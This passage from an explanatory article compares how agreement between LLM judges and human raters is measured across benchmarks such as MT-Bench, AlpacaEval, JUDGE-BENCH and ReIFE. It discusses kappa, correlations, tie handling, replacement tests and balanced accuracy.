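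The private tests that Singh and colleagues counted took place between January and March 2025, about a year after Dubois and colleagues calculated the 0.98. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older, but their evidence is indirect. Their criticism therefore affects Arena rankings from 2025 more than the one behind the 0.98. A bias of 20 or even 50 points could easily change which system comes first when the top ratings are close, but it would barely change a correlation over 38 systems whose ratings span hundreds of points.

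### Systems from 2025 and 2026

The 0.98 correlation and the two recalculations are based on systems released by mid-2024. They may not hold for current systems, partly because AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as both judge and baseline.

Strong systems beat an old baseline most of the time, so their win rates against it are close together. A system with the same Arena rating as the baseline has an expected win rate of 50%, and one rated 200 points higher has an expected win rate of 76%. For systems rated 400 and 600 points above the baseline, the expected win rates are 91% and 97%. The rating gap is the same in both pairs, but the difference in win rate falls from 26 percentage points to 6, so a small bias in the judge can reverse the order of the stronger pair. The judge also has to recognise which of two answers is better when both may be beyond what it could write.

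A newer judge would not guarantee a high correlation either. When Han and Kim compared judges from 2026 with Arena voters on nine systems, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge.

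## What happens when the same judges are scored on different data and metrics?

Changing the texts, the raters or the calculation can move the same judge's agreement with people by dozens of points. The best-known figures differ in all three. AlpacaEval has two columns below because its 69.2% is calculated across items and its 0.98 across systems.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, items | AlpacaEval, systems | G-Eval |
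|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 85% | 69.2% | 0.98 | 0.514 |
| Metric | Percentage agreement | Percentage agreement | Spearman correlation | Spearman correlation |
| Level | Items | Items | 38 systems | Items: 16 summaries per article, averaged over articles and criteria |
| Task | 80 two-turn questions | About 650 simple instructions | 805 simple instructions | Summaries of 100 news articles |
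| Item | Answers from two of six systems | A system's answer and a baseline's | A system's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's | One summary |
| Prompt and answer format | Explain, then choose A, B or a tie; both orders | Rank the two answers; random order | Choose with one token; random order; length control afterwards | Score from 1 to 5; average of 20 samples |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
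| Human raters | Mostly graduate students; single votes | Crowd workers; majority vote | Chatbot Arena users; ranking from all votes | Three experts; average rating |
| Ties | Left out | Not allowed | Not allowed for the judge, allowed for voters | Possible, but less common after averaging |

### Why GPT-4 has 85% on MT-Bench and 69% on AlpacaEval

The first two columns look the most alike because both show how often GPT-4 and people chose the same answer from a pair, but their percentages differ by 16 points.

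The prompt is not the main reason. AlpacaEval's documentation has a result for GPT-4 with a prompt from LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, did the reverse and tried AlpacaEval's prompt on MT-Bench pairs:

| | AlpacaEval's human labels | MT-Bench's human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from LMSYS | 65.3% | 85% |
| Prompt from AlpacaEval | 69.2% | 83.7% |

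(The 83.7% comes from a newer judge, GPT-4o, on 200 pairs. The LMSYS prompt in the first column may not be exactly the one in MT-Bench.)

Changing the prompt moves the figure by one to four points, while changing the data moves it by about 15 to 20.

Ties probably account for much of that difference. When Zheng and colleagues counted them, GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench was 66%, so excluding them clearly affects the figure. But 66% isn't directly comparable with AlpacaEval's figure, because everyone judging for AlpacaEval had to pick a winner. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a person named the same winner in 54% of all cases, and at least one of them called a tie in 36%. If both had been forced to pick a winner in that 36% and had agreed half the time, overall agreement would have been 54% + 18% = 72%. This is an inference, because they were allowed to call ties.

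AlpacaEval's use of majority votes has the opposite effect, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If people split in the same proportion on every pair, GPT-4's 69% agreement with the majority would correspond to about 64% with a single crowd worker. On these rough estimates, agreement is 72% on MT-Bench and 64% on AlpacaEval, and differences in the raters and the answers would account for the remaining gap of about eight points.

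People also agreed less with one another on AlpacaEval. By the same two estimates, two MT-Bench labellers would agree on 71% of forced choices and two of AlpacaEval's crowd workers on 61%. MT-Bench's pairs often matched a strong system with a very weak one, which Zheng and colleagues showed raises agreement. AlpacaEval's pairs may have been closer in quality, and its crowd workers spent well under a minute on each. No study has varied the quality gap and the time spent separately on either dataset, so the reasons for the difference remain uncertain.

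### Twenty-one judges on three datasets

Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges the same three datasets in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgements, of which roughly 120,000 come from judging every item once. The rest are repeats and runs with the answers in a different order. The datasets were:

- *MT-Bench*: 2,391 comparisons with human votes
- *JudgeBench*: 350 pairs, with maths and coding among the subjects, in which one answer is objectively correct
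- *RewardBench*: 2,981 pairs in which the dataset's makers had marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected

These are the kappas for some of the judges, with their ranks among the 21:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
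| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7th) | 0.61 (9th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8th) | 0.31 (18th) | 0.75 (18th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| All 21 judges | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.88 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

Llama 3.3 70B has a better result as a judge on MT-Bench than Minimax M2.7, but on JudgeBench, Minimax's kappa is more than twice Llama's.

The ranks on MT-Bench mean little, though, because a kappa difference of only 0.03 separates 5th place from 15th, and each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03 even if one treats the comparisons as independent. Llama's fall on JudgeBench is much too large to be due to chance, but its exact place there is also uncertain, because the five lowest judges have kappas between 0.27 and 0.33, and the margin of error with 350 items is about 0.10.

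MT-Bench ranks the judges differently from JudgeBench and RewardBench. The Spearman correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and each of the other two. One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that small errors change their order. Another may be that MT-Bench records preferences, while the other two datasets have an intended right answer, and a judge that shares people's preferences can still miss an error in a proof.

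MT-Bench also shows little of the progress that newer models make on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. The JudgeBench gains might have been larger if Norman and colleagues had let the newer models reason at length before answering, since many JudgeBench questions require reasoning.

Kappa on RewardBench can depend heavily on how the data is loaded. The standard way of loading it puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. A judge then agrees with the labels as often as it picks A, which is also its chance agreement, so its kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues had expected kappas of at most 0.05 on this dataset, but after they shuffled the order of the answers, the same pairs gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

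### Does chance explain the gap between 85% and 0.48?

On MT-Bench, percent agreement in this study is on average 38.6 points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but at the one-third chance rate they give, 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement (0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67).

Rearranging the formula shows how much a correction for chance can cost:

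p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

With three equally common labels, correcting for chance lowers the agreement figure by half the share of disagreements, or 7.5 points at 85% agreement. With two equally common labels, it lowers the figure by the whole share, or 15 points. The correction should therefore lower the figure less on MT-Bench than on a two-label dataset with the same agreement, but Norman and colleagues argue the opposite.

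The more likely cause is that the percentage leaves out human ties while the kappa includes them. Norman and colleagues don't say that the kappa includes ties, but they calculate it from the full set of human labels, which they list for MT-Bench as A, B and tie. The numbers also fit this inference well.

In the original MT-Bench study, people called a tie in about 21% of first-turn votes. Take a judge that never calls ties and agrees with people on 85% of the other 79%. Over all items it agrees on 0.79 × 0.85 = 67%. Its chance agreement is 0.79 × 0.5 = 39.5%, because it can't match a tie even by luck. Its kappa is then

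(0.672 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.46

The seven judges with 84% or 85% agreement had kappas between 0.44 and 0.51.

Of those seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4 had 84.3% agreement and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.51. A 0.6-point difference in agreement can't produce that gap in kappa on the same items. The two judges probably differed on ties, which the agreement percentages leave out.

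On RewardBench, where people had no tie option, the agreement percentages and kappas are consistent with each other. With two equally common labels, kappa should be twice the agreement rate, minus 1. Claude Opus 4.6's 94.3% agreement implies a kappa of 0.89, and the published kappa is 0.88. GPT-4o's 88.3% implies 0.77, and the published kappa is 0.75.

Norman and colleagues are right that a percentage alone overstates how well a judge agrees with people, but most of the 38.6-point difference on MT-Bench seems to come from comparing two different sets of items.

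### One judge on twenty datasets

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items in all. Where they could, they prompted the model with the instructions the human raters had received, and told it not to explain its answer. They calculated Cohen's kappa for labels such as "grammatical" and the Spearman correlation for ratings on a scale.

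These are some of the results for GPT-4o. The last column compares single human raters with the combined human label, where the dataset had enough ratings:

| What the judge assessed | Metric | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar-Natural) | Kappa | 0.84 | |
| Factual accuracy of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
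| Steps in solving maths problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | Spearman | 0.82 | |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chinese-to-English translation (WMT 2023) | Spearman | 0.17 | |

Human disagreement explains only some of this variation. One person's ratings are about as consistent with the group's on dialogue replies as on news summaries (0.56 and 0.62), but GPT-4o's correlation is less than half as high on the replies as on the summaries.

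The negative kappa for safety means GPT-4o agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive conversations, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced every unusable response with a random one. Random replacements pull kappa towards zero but can't make it clearly negative, so GPT-4o must have labelled many conversations the opposite way from people.

The G-Eval paper reports very different figures for two of the same datasets. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.35, averaged over the four criteria, while G-Eval with the older GPT-4 had 0.514. On Topical Chat the figures were 0.26 and 0.588. These gaps don't show that GPT-4o is the worse judge, because G-Eval used written evaluation steps and averaged 20 scores. It also calculated its SummEval correlations per article, while Bavaresco and colleagues seem to have used one correlation for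 all the items.

The best model also changed with the dataset. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on rating scales (0.50), but on SummEval it was behind the open models Mixtral 8x22B (0.54), Mixtral 8x7B (0.48) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.44).

In JUDGE-BENCH, all the models had higher average correlations with non-experts than with experts. This makes it less likely that AlpacaEval's figure is lower than MT-Bench's simply because crowd workers supplied its labels. But the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the comparison is weak.

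### Prompts crossed with judges

Most studies of judges use one prompt, so readers can't tell whether a result comes from the model or the prompt. ReIFE, by Liu, Shi and colleagues, tested all 375 combinations of 25 open models and 15 prompting methods on four datasets. Every item was a pair of answers with a clear human choice, and the paper averaged accuracy over both orders of the answers.

The datasets were 200 pairs from MT-Bench, 411 pairs of summaries written to specific instructions (InstruSum), and the two parts of LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer objectively follows the instruction better. In the adversarial part, the worse answer has features that could mislead a judge.

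They also tried four prompts with GPT-4o, a simple one and three from well-known benchmarks:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5% | 78.8% | 83.2% | 75.4% |
| WildBench | 95.5% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 73.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0% | 70.2% | 83.7% | 76.5% |

The simple prompt was the best on three datasets and the worst on MT-Bench. Its four-point deficit on MT-Bench could be partly chance, because that comparison used only 200 pairs. Its 14-point lead over AlpacaEval's prompt on the adversarial pairs is much less likely to be chance. The three benchmarks' developers had tested them by comparing their rankings of systems with Chatbot Arena's, so a prompt can do well in that test and still be a poor choice for judging individual answers.

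The choice of data mattered even more for weaker judges. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer on 82.5% of the natural pairs, 72.8% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.4% of the adversarial ones. The last figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the misleading features led the judge to the worse answer, as intended.

Changing the prompt hardly affected which models were the best judges. The models' ranking with the simple prompt had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with their ranking by average accuracy over all 15 methods. But the best method depended on the model. The method that has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them had the highest average accuracy over the 25 models, but it came seventh when Liu, Shi and colleagues paired each method with the model that suited it best. A method that compares the answers aspect by aspect was the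 best of the 15 on MT-Bench and the second worst on the adversarial pairs.

The evaluators' ranking on MT-Bench correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on the natural pairs and at 0.63 with their ranking on the adversarial pairs. Both correlations are higher than the 0.5 that Norman and colleagues found between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The judges in ReIFE ranged from no better than guessing to over 80% accuracy, and such a wide range makes it easier for two rankings to agree.

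More elaborate prompts rarely helped. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered average accuracy in ReIFE from 66.2% to 65.6%, and Bavaresco and colleagues found no consistent gain from it.

### Four prompts on one dataset

In 2023, Gao, Ruan and colleagues kept the judge, summaries and human ratings fixed and changed only the wording of the prompt. They added definitions of the criteria, then definitions and step-by-step instructions, and separately a single sentence telling ChatGPT that it was a human annotator. These are the Spearman correlations for relevance on SummEval:

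| Prompt | Per article | Pooled | Over system means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| With definitions | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| With definitions and instructions | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| With the sentence about its role | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Definitions alone made little difference. With the instructions, the correlation over system means fell for consistency (from 0.83 to −0.15) and fluency (from 0.89 to 0.02) as well as relevance. Both prompts that sharply lowered the correlations tell ChatGPT to imagine it is a human annotator. This may have led it to write more and give fewer usable scores, but Gao, Ruan and colleagues don't report how many scores were missing for each prompt.

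They also tested ChatGPT with the plain prompt on NewsRoom, another set of news summaries. For relevance, ChatGPT agreed better with people on NewsRoom than on SummEval when the correlation was calculated per article (0.52 against 0.43), but worse when it was calculated over system means (0.71 against 0.90).

The best evaluator changed too. BARTScore is an older metric that uses the probability a language model assigns to a text. One version had a per-article correlation for relevance of 0.60 on NewsRoom, higher than ChatGPT's, but 0.26 on SummEval, well below ChatGPT's.

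### The same scores against other raters and metrics

A judge's agreement figure can change even if its scores don't. In *HELM Instruct* (early 2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from four models on five criteria. They compared its ratings with those of two groups of crowd workers, one from Amazon Mechanical Turk and one from the company Scale. Both groups had passed a test on the same 17 examples.

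| Pearson correlation with GPT-4's ratings | Mechanical Turk | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Averages for each set of instructions | 0.85 | 0.90 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the Mechanical Turk workers' on individual answers, but more closely with the Scale workers' on averages. Scale's individual ratings may have contained more random error, which averaging reduces.

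In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, which is unusually high. Two small LLM judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score. Noisy human labels therefore can't explain the judges' poor results.

Those averages combine subjects with very different correlations. Llama's correlation was 0.59 for factual questions and 0.03 for maths. Qwen's was much higher than Llama's for maths (0.51) but lower for judging whether an answer followed instructions (0.15 against Llama's 0.46). Each subject had only 60 answers, but gaps as large as Llama's are unlikely to be due to chance.

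The same data show that where a judge does best can depend on the metric. Tiwari generated the answers at three levels of randomness. On the most random answers, Qwen's scores were closest to people's, with an average error of 15 points out of 100, but its correlation with them was lowest, at 0.18. On the least random answers, the error was 22 points and the correlation 0.31. If the most random answers were mostly bad, a judge could keep its average error low by giving nearly all of them low scores, even if it couldn't tell which were worse.

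Both judges were also very consistent. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers. Of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts, yet swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. High agreement between a judge's own runs does not show that it agrees with people, so a "reliability" of 0.99 isn't comparable to a human agreement figure.

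System-level figures also depend on the metric. When LMSYS compared evaluators in April 2024, MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval had almost the same Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena (0.913 and 0.908), but agreement with confidence was 26.1% for MT-Bench and 81.2% for AlpacaEval.

### Which figures can be converted into one another?

A reader can convert some figures exactly with a little extra information. Other conversions require the original labels, and some would require new judgements:

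| Conversion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement to kappa, or back | How often each rater used each label |
| Share of pairs in the right order to Kendall's tau | Nothing else, if there are no ties |
| Agreement with and without ties to the shares of shared ties, one-sided ties and opposite winners | The number of items behind each figure |
| Plain kappa to weighted kappa | The original labels |
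| Pearson, Spearman or Kendall to one of the others | The original scores |
| Correlation per prompt to pooled, or to system means | The original scores, with the prompt and system for each |
| Agreement with one person to agreement with a majority | Every person's vote |
| Agreement on items to correlation over systems | The original labels, with the system for each |
| Any figure to the same figure for other texts, people or judges | New judgements |

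Readers can fill in missing information with assumptions, but their conclusions may be wrong, because the same 85% agreement can correspond to a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32, depending on how common each label is.

There is also a textbook formula for turning a Pearson correlation into Kendall's tau when both sets of scores are normally distributed:

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

The formula converts a Pearson correlation of 0.90 into a tau of 0.71, but in the benchmark results that Perlitz and colleagues collected, that correlation typically went with a tau of 0.80. This error of 0.09 is larger than many of the differences between evaluators that papers report.

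No formula of this kind is necessary when the original scores are available. Shu and colleagues could calculate G-Eval's tau of 0.912 over system means only because its scores were public. Nobody could have derived it from the published per-article average of 0.418.

The original MT-Bench votes don't show which answer someone who called a tie would have picked if forced to choose. The estimate that GPT-4 would agree with people on 72% of items if nobody could call a tie therefore depends on a guess that these forced choices would match half the time. If they matched 60% of the time, the estimate would be 76%.

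No calculation can convert MT-Bench's 85% agreement into a figure comparable with G-Eval's 0.514 correlation, because no group of people judged both sets of texts. The graduate students chose between chatbots' answers for MT-Bench, and the experts rated the SummEval summaries that G-Eval used.

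## What must be reported for an agreement figure to be compared with another?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported agreement rates, LLM judges agreed with human experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, ten of them Pearson and three Spearman.

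The range shows that high agreement is possible on some clinical tasks, but it doesn't predict agreement on a new one. The 66% figure comes from GPT-5.2 choosing among four labels for how closely two medical concepts match, where random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The 96% figure comes from a panel of four LLMs scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The median doesn't describe a typical study, because only about a tenth of the 134 studies contributed to it and researchers may be more willing to publish high agreement than low.

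Comparing the medians is also misleading, because they come from different sets of studies. The median kappa of 0.78 is only five points below the median agreement, which makes the correction for chance look small. In one study that reported both measures, agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute gaps like this to one dominant category, but 0.80 agreement on two equally common labels would also give a kappa of 0.60.

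The choice of human standard can affect the figure even more. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert becomes easier to reach as the panel grows.

### One invented study, reported in full

Suppose a company wants to know if the new version of its customer-service chatbot is better than the old one. Two members of staff and an LLM judge compare the two versions' answers to 400 customer questions. The judge picks the same answer as the first person on 320 of them, so the company could simply announce "80% agreement". To let others compare that figure with their own, it would have to report much more:

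| What to report | In the invented study | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data and systems | 400 customer questions, answered by the old and new versions of one chatbot | Agreement is higher when one system is much better |
| Judge and prompt | Exact model version, settings and full prompt; answers in random order | Each of these can change the verdicts |
| Tie rule | Nobody could call a tie | Leaving out ties removes many of the hard items |
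| Level and metric | Items; 80% agreement, kappa 0.60 | A figure for whole systems answers a different question |
| Human standard | One person's choice | A majority is easier to match than one person |
| Human-human agreement | 79% on the same 400 pairs | Shows how much people themselves disagree |
| Trivial rule | The longer answer matched the first person on 64% | Shows how much agreement is possible without judging quality |
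| Confidence interval | 76% to 84% | Shows which differences could be due to chance |
| Direction of disagreements | The judge alone chose the new version 38 times and the old one 42 times | Shows whether the errors cancel out |

A model's name isn't enough to identify the judge, because companies change models without renaming them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

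The tie rule can change the result by many points. If the company had started with 500 pairs and dropped 100 that the first person called ties, the same 320 matches could count as 80% of the remaining 400 or 64% of all 500. The report also has to apply one rule throughout. Norman and colleagues apparently did not do this when they set 85% agreement beside a kappa of 0.48.

The judge's 80% agreement is 16 points higher than the agreement reached by always choosing the longer answer. On a dataset where that rule reaches 76%, the same 80% would be much weaker evidence of the judge's ability, because the margin would be only 4 points.

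Agreement between people can be fairly compared with a judge's agreement only if both are measured against the same standard. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Two people made 448 yes-or-no judgements each and had a kappa of 0.80 with one another. They then settled their disagreements, and three LLM judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the settled labels. Measured against those same labels, the two people would have a kappa of about 0.90, well above the best judge's 0.75. This is because whenever they disagreed, the settled label had to match one of them, so on average each disagreed with the settled labels only half as often as with the other person. Comparing the best judge's 0.75 with 0.80 therefore makes it look closer to human performance than it is.

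The confidence interval in the invented study comes from the usual approximation:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.80 ± 0.04

This assumes 400 independent items. If the company had used 100 questions with four pairs of answers each, and the judge had been either right on all four pairs or wrong on all four, the interval would run from 72% to 88%. The 448 judgements in Reese and colleagues' study cover seven criteria for 64 replies to 16 prompts, so treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. Resampling whole prompts instead of single judgements avoids this.

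Suppose a second company reports 84% agreement on 400 different pairs. Even if everything else matches, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the second judge may be no better. If both judges had assessed the same 400 pairs, the comparison could be much more precise. For example, if only the second judge was right on 23 pairs and only the first on 7, the difference would still be four points, but its interval would be about 1 to 7. Publishing the individual verdicts would let other researchers make this comparison.

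Tiwari reports several of these details for two small judges that scored answers from 0 to 100. The 95% intervals for their correlations with people overlap heavily (0.15 to 0.41 for Llama 3 8B and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen 2.5 7B), so the correlations give little reason to prefer either. The average errors are more informative, because Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's about 10.

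### Tests of whether a judge can replace a person

Even with a complete report, the reader must decide whether 80% agreement is good enough. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues also ran on MT-Bench, is meant to give a yes or no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The test sets each person aside in turn and compares the LLM's labels and that person's with the remaining people's labels. On each item, the closer match gets a point, and both get one if they match equally well. The LLM wins against that person if its share of items with a point is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using an LLM. It passes the test if, after a correction for the number of comparisons, it wins against at least half of the people.

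Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better than the person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The LLM's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the LLM beats the person because the five-point gap is significantly below the 20-point limit. With ε at 0.1, the gap is not significantly below the limit, and the LLM loses. The same labels therefore lead to a win against an expert but a loss against a crowd worker. A pass means that the LLM is not too much worse for its price, and readers need to know ε to interpret it.

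The prompt can also decide the result. On SummEval, none of the six LLMs passed with a plain prompt. When Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples and repeated the test on random samples of 100 items, GPT-4o-mini beat 77% of the human annotators on average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which isn't the case in 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected. Their AltRA-Test instead draws three human labels at random for each item, regardless of who gave them. The LLM passes if replacing one of those labels with its own increases disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by at most 10%. To pass, it may lower an alpha of 0.60 among people to 0.56, but an alpha of 0.90 only to 0.89.

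In simulations with known correct labels, 100 items were enough for AltRA-Test to accept 88% of the LLMs that were more accurate than people, while it accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. On real data, a set of images with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

But because the allowance grows with human disagreement, an LLM that labels items at random can pass when people hardly agree. This happened in the simulations when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if people reach an alpha of at least 0.2. An LLM can also fail when people agree closely. On a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one label with an LLM's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

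*Judge's Verdict*, by Han and colleagues, takes another approach. Its second step, after the correlation test, compares a judge's average kappa with the kappas that people have with one another:

z = (judge's kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. Mean human kappa was high, at 0.801, probably because the people had reference answers to compare with and had passed a training phase. A human-like result on this task doesn't show that the judge would be human-like when choosing between two poems.

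The z-scores are less exact than they look. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation depends on three numbers. The cut-off of 1 is also a choice, and 18 judges would pass with a cut-off of 0.5 and 33 with 1.96. The published z-scores also don't fit a human mean of 0.801. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which would make it almost exactly average, while one with 0.804 has a z of 1.01 and counts as super-consistent. Han and colleagues note that the human average varies with the LLM added to the group, which may explain this. The kappas are easier to interpret than the two categories.

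### When more than one label is reasonable

All the measures so far treat a person's choice as the only right answer. Suppose people decide whether 100 comments are toxic. For 20 of them, they find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but they have to pick one and choose "no". One judge also rates both answers reasonable for those 20 but chooses "yes", and it matches people on the other 80. A second judge chooses "no" on those 20 but gets ten of the clear comments wrong. The second judge has 90% agreement and the first has 80%, although the first never gave an answer that people considered unreasonable.

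In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges chosen by their agreement with such forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with a method that allows several reasonable answers.

One paper proposes asking people to mark every answer they find reasonable, then comparing how often people and the judge accept each one. Adding a "maybe" option can serve the same purpose. In simulations for an earlier version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the metric. One rating per item on a form with a complete set of options worked as well as three on a form with an incomplete set.

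A new metric can't make up for missing ratings, as the earlier version's study of toxic comments shows. The dataset had only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed none would, ordinary agreement picked the best of five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 61% of comments. The proposed metric picked Mistral Small, which matched people on 6%. When they assumed 40% would, Claude matched people on 42% of comments, while the proposed metric picked a judge that matched them on 96%. Which metric picks the better judge therefore depends on how ambiguous the comments are, and finding that out requires people's answers.

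### When bad answers are rare

Percentage agreement and kappa both depend on how common each label is, which can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with 1,000 answers, of which 83 break a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
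| Percentage agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

(The kappas follow from the counts.)

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a judge's *sensitivity*, the share of bad answers it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of good answers it accepts. Judge A catches 76% of the bad answers and accepts 85% of the good ones, so its balanced accuracy is 81%. A judge that accepted every answer would have 92% agreement here but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. If bad answers were more common but no easier or harder to recognise, neither judge's balanced accuracy would change.

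Collot and colleagues recommend it for comparing how often different systems give bad answers. If a share x of a system's answers is bad, the share that the judge flags is

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

When x rises by some amount, y rises by that amount times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This factor is called *Youden's J*, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. If one system gives 10% bad answers and another 20%, judge A flags about 21% and 27%, a gap of 6.1 points. Judge B flags about 12% and 17%, a gap of 4.9 points.

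In a simulation with 100,000 cases, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy out of three was also the one that ranked the systems best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

The advantage is smaller than the two gaps suggest, because judge A's false alarms also add noise. By the standard sample-size formula, judge A needs about 9% fewer answers than judge B to distinguish systems with 10% and 20% bad answers, but about 7% more if the rates are 2% and 4%. The formula for y assumes that a judge recognises every system's bad answers equally well. If it misses bad answers more often when they come from models in its own family, those systems will look too safe, and this won't be visible in a balanced accuracy calculated for all systems together.

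Balanced accuracy requires a correct label for every item, but Guerdan and colleagues argue that there often isn't one. It therefore suits questions with clear rules, such as whether a reply contains a phone number, better than matters of taste. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy adequate for comparing two answers, because the labels in that task are naturally balanced.

Measures of whether a judge can replace people can have the same problem with uneven labels. Calderon and colleagues also set aside one person and rank judges by how often they match the remaining people at least as well as that person does. On SummEval, Mistral 7B ranked first of six by this measure (0.62), although its correlation with people was only 0.12. GPT-4o scored lower (0.48) but had a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to label imbalance. When most summaries get top marks,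 a judge can stay close to people's scores without telling which summaries are worse.

### Which figure suits which purpose

When two systems are close, one needs to know which of them the judge tends to favour when it disagrees with people. In the invented study, the first person preferred the new chatbot's answer on 220 of the 400 questions (55%) and the judge on 216 (54%), so their 80 disagreements almost cancelled out. If most of the disagreements had favoured the old version, the judge could have picked the wrong winner with the same 80% agreement, as in the bakery example. The useful figure is therefore the judge's win rate minus the person's, here −1 point with an interval of about −5 to 3. A judge that may be off by five points can't reliably pick the winner when people prefer one system 52% of the time.

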